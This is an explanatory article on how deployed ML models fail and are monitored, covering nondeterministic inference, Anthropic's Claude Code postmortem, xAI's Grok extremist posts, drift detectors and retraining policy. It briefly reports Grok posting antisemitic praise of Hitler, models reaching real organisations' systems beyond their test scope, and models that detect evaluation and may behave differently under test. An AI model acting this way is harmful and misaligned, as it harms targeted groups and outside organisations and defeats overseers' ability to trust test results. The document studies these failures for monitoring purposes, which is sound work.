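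The problem also disappeared at some text lengths and batch sizes. With texts of 512 tokens, batching had no effect on one model's scores. With 384 tokens, it changed more than half of the steps in batches of 8 and 16 but none in a batch of 32. A developer who tested only 512-token texts would have concluded that the model was perfectly repeatable.

Engineers can prevent the variation by keeping the order of the additions the same for every batch size, a property called batch invariance. With this change, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for another serving program, which had produced up to 18 different outputs in a test of 50 trials. The change slows the system down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, although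 its researchers had not put much work into optimising the code.

When a server's answers vary with traffic, the main harm is that faults become harder to diagnose. An engineer who reruns a failed request may get a good answer only because traffic has dropped, and wrongly conclude that somebody has fixed the fault. There is no reason to expect a busy server's answers to be worse on average than a quiet one's.

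### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Half a year after the first postmortem, users again complained that Claude had gotten worse, this time in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the product around the model. These changes did not affect customers who used the model directly through the API.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
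|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| Old reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March | 10 April |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April |

Reasoning effort controls the length of the model's chain of thought. At the high setting, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests suggested that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable, so the company made medium the default and told users in the program. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and many found the program less intelligent. Anthropic made this trade-off deliberately and now calls it the wrong one.

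The second change did contain a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can use it later. To make it cheaper to resume a session after a break of more than an hour, Anthropic's engineers wanted to delete the old reasoning once. Instead, after one such break, the software deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If Claude had decided to leave a settings file alone because another program depended on it, that reasoning would be gone two turns later, and Claude might edit the file.

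Anthropic believes the bug also made some users reach their usage limits sooner than they expected. Servers keep a processed copy of a conversation, called a cache, so that they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each message. Because the software kept deleting text, the conversation no longer matched the cache, so the servers couldn't reuse it.

The faulty code got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own daily use of the tool. The bug affected only sessions that users had left idle, and two unrelated experiments inside the company made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later had two of its models review the code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Because this test covered only one known bug, it is weak evidence of how many unknown bugs such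 a review would catch.

The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls (actions such as opening a file) and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This was one result among several, so the typical loss may have been smaller.

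### What users made of Anthropic's explanation

Many customers were angry about how long Anthropic took to explain Claude Code's decline. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Several people said they felt "gaslit". Some suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had quietly reduced quality to save it. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but wrote in its postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models.

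That denial holds for the model itself, which stayed the same, but the company did knowingly accept slightly weaker results from Claude Code when it lowered the default effort. It says it did so to cut delays and help users stay within their limits, and nothing published shows that the real motive was to save its own computing power. The suspicion was not unreasonable, though, because the first two changes would both have reduced costs if they had worked as intended.

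It is harder to say how much worse Claude Code became. The head of one security firm said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality by tracking defects, security issues and how often Claude completed its tasks. Nolan doesn't explain how the team combined these into one figure. Nolan also cites tests by Veracode, another security firm, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1. These tests compare two models and the results are almost equal, so they are little evidence that the tool declined in March.

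Stella Laurenzo did a more useful outside analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that she found the model reasoned less over time and increasingly edited code before researching it. Either lower effort or deleted reasoning could cause these changes.

InfoQ also reports that one user confirmed the length instructions were still there after Anthropic said it had removed them, but it doesn't say how the user checked. The user's workaround for these and other instructions improved the results, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's finding that the length limit had lowered quality. That support is weak because the workaround also targeted the model's failure to reread its sources, and correcting that could improve the results regardless of the length limit.

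### Grok's extremist posts in July 2025

The length limit made Claude Code somewhat worse at programming. Prompt instructions can do far more damage, if xAI's explanation of what happened to its chatbot Grok is correct. On 8 July 2025, Grok answered users of the social network X with antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI's account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, blames a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update changed a part of the code that supplied Grok with its instructions, and accidentally brought back some old ones. It was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The company then tested the instructions separately and identified the lines responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".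 Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. In a thread full of extremist posts, a reply in the same tone would be extremist too.

Early press reports had blamed a different instruction. Over the preceding weekend, xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and it removed this line on the day of the posts, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI soon added back a similar line that required empirical evidence, so it evidently didn't consider the instruction the main cause.

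The timing supports xAI's account, since the worst posts came within hours of the update on 7 July. But Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that Grok had already claimed on 5 July that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios, which the update can't explain. In its first statement, xAI also mentioned improving Grok's training, but it later said that the underlying model wasn't at fault.

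Outsiders accepted xAI's explanation only in part. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, said a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. If one prompt was all that prevented Nazi rhetoric, he said, that would be like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. But he spoke before xAI published its full account, and he was discussing the weekend's instruction rather than the old ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called the explanation "a flimsy excuse" and noted that xAI reveals little about Grok's training data or how it shapes the model's behaviour.

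In May 2025, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and promised that nobody would be able to change prompts without review. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), released by Senator Hickenlooper's office, asked which checks xAI had actually introduced and whether its tests before the May and July updates had given any warning.

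The newer Grok 4 soon had a related problem. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme, and that when they asked its opinion on a topic, it looked up what Elon Musk or xAI had said. No outdated instruction had caused this behavior, but xAI changed the prompts to stop it.

### Where engineering error ends and the model's conduct begins

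One way to tell a software fault from a model fault is to repair the software, leave the model and the request unchanged, and see whether the bad output goes away. In the case of the corrupted tokens, the same Claude model answered in ordinary English once Anthropic had reversed the wrong setting, so the model itself didn't need correcting.

The test is less conclusive for prompts, because the output depends on both the instruction and how the model responds to it. Suppose developers try two models with two prompts and count the extremist replies in every 1,000:

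| | Normal prompt | Prompt with the old instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 50 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 |

Changing model A's prompt removes all 50 bad replies, and switching to model B with the same prompt removes 49. So both the prompt and the model caused the replies. xAI's experiments compared prompts on its own model, as in the first row. It reported no comparison with other models, so its evidence can show that the old instructions were necessary for the outburst, but not that any chatbot would have reacted to them the same way. I suspect most wouldn't have, since none of the quoted lines mentions Jews or Hitler.

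Even when changing a prompt helps, the prompt may not have caused the problem. OpenAI first responded to the flattering version of GPT-4o by editing its system prompt, but the company traced the problem to training.

The same question arises when a model can act as well as write. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured test environments had let its models reach the systems of real organisations. The configuration was an engineering mistake, and correcting it removes that access. A model's conduct may also have been at fault, depending on its instructions and the information it had. If it had good reason to treat every system it could reach as part of the exercise, it was following its instructions on the wrong target. But a model that carried on despite clear signs that a system was real could do so again after another configuration mistake.

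Developers can test how a model handles such mistakes before release by making them on purpose. They can give the model outdated or badly worded instructions, or place it in a sealed test environment with simulated outside systems that its task doesn't cover, and count how often it does something harmful. A model that rarely does harm in these tests gives the company more time to find the next wrong setting before it leads to harm.

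## How monitoring detects a failing model

Monitoring means continuing to measure a model, and the system around it, while people use it. Tests before release can't catch problems that arise later, such as when somebody changes a setting or a disease becomes rarer. How well monitoring works depends mainly on how soon the correct answers are known. An airline can check its delay forecasts the same day, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and nobody ever checks most of a chatbot's answers.

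### When correct answers arrive quickly

If ground truth arrives soon after each prediction, engineers can track the error rate directly. They then have to decide when a rise is too large to be chance. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, does this in four steps:

1. After each case, calculate the error rate so far, p, and its standard error, s = √(p × (1 − p) / n), where n is the number of cases.
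2. Keep the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest.
3. If p + s climbs to that lowest p plus two of its standard errors, issue a warning. DDM then starts to build a new model while the old one continues to make predictions, as *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) explains.
4. If p + s climbs to three standard errors above, declare drift and switch to the new model.

Suppose a model's error rate jumps from 10% to 20%. If the jump comes after 1,000 cases, DDM signals drift about 240 cases later. If it comes after 100,000 cases, DDM takes about 1,900 cases to signal drift, because p averages the new errors with a much longer record at the old rate. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) mentions that DDM can become insensitive over long periods.

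ADWIN (adaptive windowing), from 2007, compares recent cases with older ones instead of averaging them together. *Data stream mining for predicting software build outcomes using source code metrics* (2016) describes the procedure:

1. Add each new case to a window of recent cases.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, at every possible point.
3. Compare the error rates of the two parts.
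4. If they differ by more than a threshold at any split, drop the older part. Otherwise keep the whole window, which continues to grow.

With n₁ and n₂ cases in the two parts and n in total, the original threshold is:

√((1/n₁ + 1/n₂) × ln(4n/δ) / 2)

Here δ is the accepted chance of a false alarm at each step. With δ at 5%, ADWIN needs about 1,600 cases to detect the same jump if it comes after 1,000 good ones, but only about 730 if it comes after 10,000. A long record slows DDM but speeds up ADWIN by giving it a more precise baseline. ADWIN is slower than DDM on the short record because its threshold allows for the greatest possible variation in errors. Versions that use the measured variation react sooner.

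Both methods are about 20 years old, but researchers still compare new detectors with them. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) calls DDM one of the field's most foundational benchmarks.

Even when outcomes are known quickly, they can be a misleading test of a model if people act on its predictions. If a nurse responds to a correct sepsis alert and prevents the sepsis, the alert will look like a false alarm in the record. The model's measured accuracy therefore falls as staff prevent more of the cases it correctly predicts.

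### When only the inputs are available

If the correct answers come late or never, engineers can still compare recent inputs with the training data. A simple measure, common in banking, is the population stability index. It sorts cases into groups and adds up one term for each group:

index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 50% of a lender's applicants used to be employees, 30% were retired and 20% were self-employed. The shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%:

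(0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4/0.5) + 0 + (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.022 + 0 + 0.041 ≈ 0.06

By custom, an index below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change, so this lender would get no alarm. But if its model is wrong on 2% of employees, 5% of retired people and 20% of the self-employed, the model's overall error rate has risen from 6.5% to 8.3%. The customary thresholds have no fixed connection with accuracy, and they aren't adjusted for sample size. With ten groups and only 100 new applicants, the index averages about 0.09 even when the applicant population hasn't changed.

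Statistical tests account for sample size. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of numbers, such as the ages of the patients in the training data and the ages of new patients. For every age, it calculates the share of patients at or below that age in each set. Its result is the largest difference between the two shares. If 60% of the training patients were 65 or younger but only 45% of the new ones are, the result is at least 0.15. With 1,000 patients in each set, a result above about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level.

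A test that checks one input at a time can miss a change in how inputs combine. Suppose half the training patients were young with low blood pressure and half were old with high blood pressure. If half the new patients are young with high blood pressure and half are old with low blood pressure, the distributions of age and blood pressure are each unchanged.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such a change. It uses a formula that scores the similarity of any two cases, close to 1 if they are nearly identical and close to 0 if they are very different:

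MMD² = average similarity among old cases + average similarity among new cases − 2 × average similarity between old and new cases

If the old and new cases come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a result is too large to be due to chance, software pools the old and new cases, splits them at random many times and counts how often a split gives a result at least as large. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of cases, so MMD is slow on large samples.

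### Which detectors noticed a change

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such detectors on small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They changed the test images in ten ways, for instance by adding noise, rotating them or removing some images of one class. An image contains too many pixels for most tests to work well, so they also ran the tests on shorter summaries of each image. The table shows the share of changes that each approach detected, by the number of new images:

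| Approach | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the model's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on summaries from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| A second model trained to tell old images from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best approach overall used the probabilities the model already produces for each class, so a developer can monitor an existing classifier without building anything new.

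Small changes were hard to detect. The best approach detected weak noise in only 10% of runs, even with 10,000 images. When some images of one class were missing, it detected the change in 7% of runs with 200 images and 70% with 10,000. The averages in the table depend on which changes the researchers chose, so the ranking is more useful than the percentages.

A detector can also find a real change that doesn't matter. The tests found a significant difference between MNIST's official training and test sets, because the handwritten sixes leaned slightly differently. In another experiment, the new images showed objects from angles that weren't in the training data. The tests detected this too, but the model was as accurate as before.

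To tell harmful changes from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that the second model considers most typical of the new data, and checking the original model on those. They needed to label only 0.1% to 1% of the images. But because this tests the model on the most unusual cases, it could exaggerate the damage if only some cases have changed.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

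A more ambitious method estimates the model's accuracy on new data without any labels for that data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues do this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) with a threshold on the model's confidence. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 labelled test cases wrong. They find the confidence level that exactly 100 of those cases fall below, say 0.7. If 180 of the next 1,000 unlabelled cases fall below 0.7, they estimate that accuracy has dropped from 90% to 82%.

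The threshold comes from the model's actual error rate rather than from trusting its confidence scores, so the estimate would still be good for a model that is overconfident by the same amount everywhere.

The method worked well when the new images showed the same kinds of things as the old ones. On new versions of ImageNet, its estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for averaging the model's confidence. It did much worse when familiar categories contained unfamiliar members, for example if a model had learned "dog" from some breeds and was then shown others. On four sets of this kind, the average error was between 7 and 18 points, though the other methods tested did even worse.

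Monitoring a model's confidence has a serious limitation, because confidence can stay high while accuracy falls on a group the training data left out.

### Estimating how common each class has become

The section on drift used the share of positive tests to estimate how many patients were ill. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this to any number of classes. For each class i that the model can output, they write one equation:

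new share of output i = sum over all classes j of (share of class j that the model labels i) × (new share of class j)

The shares in the first bracket come from old, labelled data, and the left-hand side comes from counting the model's recent outputs. There is one equation per class, so software can solve for the new share of each class.

Suppose a simple model flags every patient with a cough as having flu. It flags 80% of flu patients and 10% of everyone else. When 10% of patients had flu, it flagged 17% of them all, and now it flags 31%. If p is the new share with flu:

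0.31 = 0.8 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p)

This gives p = 30%. The model has to tell the classes apart, but it doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated. If it flagged 30% of flu patients and 20% of everyone else, a one-point error in the share of patients flagged would move the estimate by ten points. The method also requires every class to appear in the old data and the change to be a pure label shift.

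### Why inputs alone can't reveal every failure

The cough data fit another explanation equally well. Perhaps the clinic now attracts more people with coughs, and a patient with a cough is no more likely to have flu than before. That would be covariate shift:

| | Before | After, if label shift | After, if covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a cough | 17% | 31% | 31% |
| Patients with flu | 10% | 30% | 16% |
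| Accuracy of the cough rule | 89% | 87% | 82% |

The last two columns have the same inputs and outputs, so no calculation on that data can show which column is true. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without restrictions on the model, its new accuracy can be calculated from old labelled data and new inputs only if some assumption about the change determines what the correct answers now are.

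Concept drift can be invisible to a monitor that receives only a model's inputs and outputs. When the EU adopted a stricter limit for lead in workers' blood in February 2024, the workers' blood didn't change that day. A model that applied the older standards would have received the same test results in March as in January, and given the same advice with the same confidence. The monitor would have received identical data whether or not the limit had changed, so it couldn't have detected the change.

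Tests for changes in a model's inputs are worth running because inputs often change when the correct answers do. But finding no change is only weak evidence that the model is still accurate. The only general way to check accuracy is to get correct answers for some recent cases, for instance by paying experts to label a random sample each week.

### Keeping false alarms under control

Monitoring many inputs produces many false alarms. If a hospital tests 100 inputs a day at the 5% level, it should expect about five false alarms daily. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so the hospital would test each input at 0.05%. This lowers the chance of any false alarm on a given day to at most 5%, but it also makes real changes harder to detect. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that many separate tests with this correction did about as well as a single joint test.

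The correction accounts for testing many inputs at once, but not for repeating the tests every day. A 5% chance of a false alarm each day still adds up to about 18 false alarms a year, and staff who investigate several of them may start ignoring later alarms.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, address both this problem and the problem of harmless changes. Their test raises an alert only when:

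lower bound on the current error rate > upper bound on the original error rate + tolerance

Suppose a model's error rate before release was 10%, with an upper bound of 11%, and the company will tolerate a rise of 5 points. The test raises an alert once the lower bound on the current error rate passes 16%. If customers get older but the model predicts just as well for them, the test is unlikely ever to raise an alert.

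The lower bound uses a wider margin of error than usual so that it holds at all times simultaneously. The chance of ever raising a false alarm can therefore stay below 5%, even if engineers check after every case for years. ADWIN's δ limits only the chance of a false alarm at each step.

Wider bounds slow alerts. The test also needs correct answers for at least some cases, although they may arrive late. Because the test averages the error rate since monitoring began, a long good record can delay an alert, as with DDM. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point to find recent changes. A false alarm will then eventually happen, so the guarantee becomes a long average time between false alarms.

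Later work has refined this approach. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay before an alert is shorter when the error rises more. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also limits false alarms and aims to shorten the delay. Prediction-powered methods generally use a model to label most cases and a small set of true labels to correct that model's mistakes. This could make monitoring much cheaper where expert labels are expensive, but the true labels have to come from recent cases, or the correction will go out of date.

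### Four ways to monitor a language model

Language models rarely get prompt ground truth, and a question may have many acceptable answers. Developers therefore combine several weaker methods.

**Fixed test sets.** Engineers send the same questions to the live system every day or week and score the answers. Because the questions stay the same, a lower score points to a change in the model, the prompt or the software rather than in the users. But a fixed set won't reveal that users have started to ask about something new, and its answer key can become outdated. The questions also have to take the same route as customers' requests, as the misrouted requests to Claude showed.

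A canary release, which sends a small share of requests to a new version, can catch severe faults early, but a service with little traffic can't rely on it to catch subtle ones. Suppose users complain about 1% of answers and a new version raises this to 1.2%. If complaints are independent, the new version must handle about 23,000 requests for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A service with 100,000 requests a day that sends 1% of them to the new version would need more than three weeks, while one with 100 million would need about half an hour. If the new version raises complaints to 5% instead, a few hundred requests are enough.

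**Model graders.** A second language model can grade far more answers than people can read, but its mistakes distort the measured failure rate. Suppose a grader fails 80% of bad answers and 5% of good ones. If 3% of answers are bad, it fails 7.25% of all answers. If 6% are bad, it fails 9.5%, so the measured rate rises by less than a third when the real rate doubles. Developers can correct for this with the flu equation above if people have checked enough of the grader's verdicts to measure its error rates. They also need to keep using the same version of the grader, because a new one may be stricter or more lenient.

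User complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. But users can't report a wrong answer they believe, and those who like the model's flattery won't complain about it. A sudden rise in complaints is more informative than their usual level, which depends on how easy it is to complain.

### How many questions a test needs

Small drops in quality escape most tests because the tests are too short. Suppose the old version of a model gets 80% of questions right and the new one gets 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, each version must answer n questions, chosen independently:

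n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The difference between the versions is squared in the denominator, so detecting a smaller drop takes far more questions. A drop of one point would take about 25,600 questions per version, while a drop of ten points would take about 290.

Asking both versions the same questions reduces the number. Some questions are easy and some are hard, and in two separate samples, one version may get more of the hard ones by luck. With the same questions, this luck cancels out and only the questions on which the versions differ matter. If the old version alone is right on a share b of the questions and the new version alone on a share c:

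n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²

To detect a three-point drop, the test needs about 600 questions if b is 5% and c is 2%, but about 1,700 if the versions disagree more often, with b at 11.5% and c at 8.5%.

A language model may also give different answers to the same question, because its software picks tokens at random or because the batch size changes the rounding. Engineers can measure this variation by running the old version twice on the same questions. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise but requires more requests.

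A test of 3,000 questions can detect a three-point drop in the overall score, but if only 100 of them are about medicine, it would probably miss a ten-point drop in the medicine score. Testing every subject separately brings back many false alarms, so developers have to decide in advance which subjects matter most.

### When to run the tests

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends validating a model after initial training, retraining or fine-tuning, and before every deployment. It also recommends periodic validation in operation if the remaining risk isn't acceptable, and leaves the frequency to each organisation's risk analysis. The failures in Claude Code and Grok suggest that a change to a prompt, a default setting or the sampling code should count as a new deployment.

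More frequent tests find faults sooner but cost more. Suppose a fault begins at a random moment and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it. With weekly tests, the average delay is about five days, because the next test is three and a half days away on average and missed detections add nearly two more. Daily tests of the same size cut the delay to about 18 hours, but they cost seven times as much and, at the 5% significance level, raise about 18 false alarms a year instead of two or three.

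The guide advises keeping test data separate from the training data and the model, mainly so that an attacker can't alter both. The separation also protects against accidents in a shared data pipeline that would corrupt both.

The guide also warns that validation depends on how representative the test data are, and running a test more often doesn't fill its gaps.

### What practitioners told NIST

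The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked people who monitor AI systems what they find difficult. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, also known as NIST AI 800-4, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025. One was for 33 people from federal agencies, another for 26 outside experts and the largest for 157 participants. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements and extracts from the papers by topic. This produced six categories of monitoring:

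- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
- **Operations:** whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service.
- **Human factors:** how people interact with it, and whether its outputs are clear and of high quality.
- **Security:** whether it is open to attack or misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws, standards and guidelines.
- **Large-scale impacts:** whether its wider effects help people to flourish.

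Most of the methods in this section belong to the first category. In that category, participants seemed more concerned with how to measure than with what to measure. They asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and complained about a shortage of high-quality ground truth. One paper in the review points out that correct labels are often late, expensive or unavailable after release. Participants also wanted agreed baselines, and thresholds for when a change in performance should trigger a review.

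Human factors came up more in the workshops than in the papers, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. For example, participants said people tend to ignore pop-up feedback surveys unless they are unhappy, so the answers are a poor guide to how well a system works for everyone else.

Privacy limits what engineers can look at. To find out why a chatbot failed, they may need to read the conversation, which could contain medical or financial details. Removing names may not be enough, because timestamps and a record of what an AI agent did could still identify its user. Summaries of many conversations protect people better but leave out the details engineers need. Logs may also be scattered across several systems, and a company that builds on another company's model often can't inspect the model or its training data.

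Participants repeatedly complained about the lack of standards. They said it was often unclear what to monitor, which tools to trust and where to report a problem. Each AI incident database uses its own criteria, so their counts are hard to compare. Cost and a shortage of qualified staff are also obstacles, and some participants said companies have little incentive to report incidents.

Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in a test than in normal use. Rao and colleagues mention this as a problem for fixed test sets in particular. If models do behave differently, a developer could repeat the same test every day and get good scores that don't reflect what users receive. Test questions that look like real requests reduce this risk, and so does grading a sample of real conversations, if privacy rules allow it.

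The NIST report is good evidence of what experts find difficult, but it doesn't test any monitoring method or measure how often monitoring fails. Two of the workshops were by invitation only. The literature review stopped in June 2025, so it leaves out the incidents at Anthropic and xAI described above. The main problems the report describes still seem current, since NIST's *New Report*, which announced the document in March 2026, lists detecting drift and declining performance among the remaining barriers.

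Participants were also unsure what to do after an alarm. The OWASP AI Exchange lists several options: investigate the cause, keep using the model if the decline is temporary and tolerable, return to an earlier version, limit the system to less risky tasks, have people check its outputs, or switch it off. It helps to decide beforehand who can make the choice and how large a drop in performance justifies each response, because the model continues to fail while the company decides.

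## Retraining, updating and rolling back

The right response to a failing model depends on why it is failing.

| What went wrong | Usual response | What the response doesn't repair |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, prompt or setting is faulty | Roll back to the last good version | Harm already done, and the old version's own faults |
| Live inputs arrive wrong or missing | Repair the pipeline | Bad records that may enter the next training set |
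| Cases are ranked well, but the probabilities are off | Recalibrate | Poor ranking |
| The relation between inputs and correct answers has changed | Retrain on recent data | Anything the recent data lack or get wrong |
| The model predicts the wrong thing, or nobody has data they can trust | Withdraw the model or limit its use | The original task, which people now have to do |

Engineers often have to act before they know the cause of a problem. If it began soon after a release, they can roll back first and investigate later. But a rollback doesn't help against drift, because the earlier version is at least as out of date. They can also withdraw a model temporarily. During the first wave of COVID-19, one hospital paused its sepsis alerts because the pattern of alerts had changed, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

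Retraining is a bad response to faulty data. In the earlier sepsis example, a broken laboratory connection turned every missing lactate result into a zero. Suppose it stays broken for months and the hospital retrains the model on records from that period. Lactate is zero for every patient, so the data contain no information about it, and the usual penalty on large weights pushes its weight to zero. The new model may score well on test data from the same months. But when a technician restores the connection, it ignores the real results, whereas the original model would have worked again.

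Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, point out that a detector that tracks only errors may not distinguish corrupted inputs from real drift. Their software therefore checks the inputs first for averages more than three standard deviations from normal, too many missing values, and values that have stopped changing. It updates its baseline only with data that pass these checks, so that a long-lasting fault doesn't gradually become the new normal.

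### Retraining on a schedule or on a trigger

A team can retrain at fixed intervals or wait until a drift detector or a rising error rate triggers it. Waiting for evidence sounds more sensible, but it did worse in a large simulation. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, ran 3,933 simulated deployments with a limited number of retrainings and a delay before each new model took over. The table shows average accuracy after the drift began, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings:

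| Data | Fixed schedule | Error threshold | ADWIN detector | Never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 65.8% | 61.1% | 58.1% | 50.5% |
| Network intrusions | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 28.7% |
| Loan defaults | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 48.9% |

The error threshold reacted to noise. With short delays on the synthetic data, it used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the drift and none after it. The budgets were 5, 10 and 20 retrainings, which also average 11.7, so it must have used its whole budget before the drift in each of those runs. ADWIN often missed gradual drift. Triggers did slightly better than the schedule only when the data kept switching between two states, and that difference could have been due to chance.

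These results partly reflect badly set triggers. A threshold that always fires too early is too low, and a minimum gap between retrainings would have helped. Longer delays raised the threshold method's accuracy after abrupt drift from 49.3% to 71.7%, because they stopped it from using up its budget. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that a learned policy beat a fixed schedule with the same number of retrainings when labels arrived late. Good triggers can therefore beat a schedule, but they are easier to get badly wrong.

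Dasari also tested models that adjusted their parameters slightly after every case. With these updates, no retraining policy did meaningfully better than never retraining. But these were simple linear models that received the correct answer immediately after each prediction. A bank that waits years to see whether a loan is repaid can't update its model this way.

Retraining more often doesn't always help. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed six years of emergency department records. The AUC averaged 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three.

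### A simple cost model

Suppose a retraining costs K, including staff time and testing, and removes all the loss from drift. The daily loss then grows by c each day. If a team retrains every T days, the loss over one cycle is about c × T²/2, so the average cost per day is:

K/T + c × T/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −K/T² + c/2, equals zero:

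T = √(2K/c)

If retraining a model costs $5,000 (K) and the daily cost of its errors rises by $100 (c) each day after retraining, the best interval between retrainings is 10 days. The average cost is then $1,000 a day, half of it for retraining and half for errors. Retraining every 5 days or every 20 would cost $1,250 a day, so the estimates of K and c needn't be precise. A team that thought c was four times its true value would retrain twice as often as it should and pay only 25% more.

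The model ignores several things that can matter more than the interval:

- Drift may be sudden. If a new law changes the correct answers overnight, the loss jumps at once, and waiting for the next scheduled date is expensive.
- Labels may arrive late. If they take 30 days, each new model is already 30 days behind when it goes live. This adds $3,000 a day to the cost in the example, and retraining more often can't remove it.
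- A new version may be faulty. If 2% of releases cause $100,000 of damage, each retraining really costs $7,000, and the best interval rises to about 12 days.
- Seasonal models can recover without retraining when the season returns.

Some losses also can't sensibly be given in dollars, such as a missed case of sepsis.

### Forecasting whether retraining will pay

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, don't assume that losses grow steadily. They minimise:

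total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. The paper proves that the best number of retrainings over T periods is at most T − √(α/L), where L is the largest difference in error rate between models trained on consecutive periods. If T is 10, α is 0.9 and L is 0.01 (one percentage point), the limit is about 0.5. That is less than one retraining, so the team should keep its old model.

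When the limit doesn't settle the question, their method uses results from a few earlier periods to forecast how accurate the current model and possible new ones would be. It retrains if doing so lowers a pessimistic estimate of the total cost (the 95th percentile). The table shows the results for predicting whether electricity prices would rise or fall:

| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 |
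|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| CARA, an earlier method | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| ADWIN, sensitive setting | 1.2 | 2.39 | 1.2 | 3.32 |
| Perfect knowledge of the future | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

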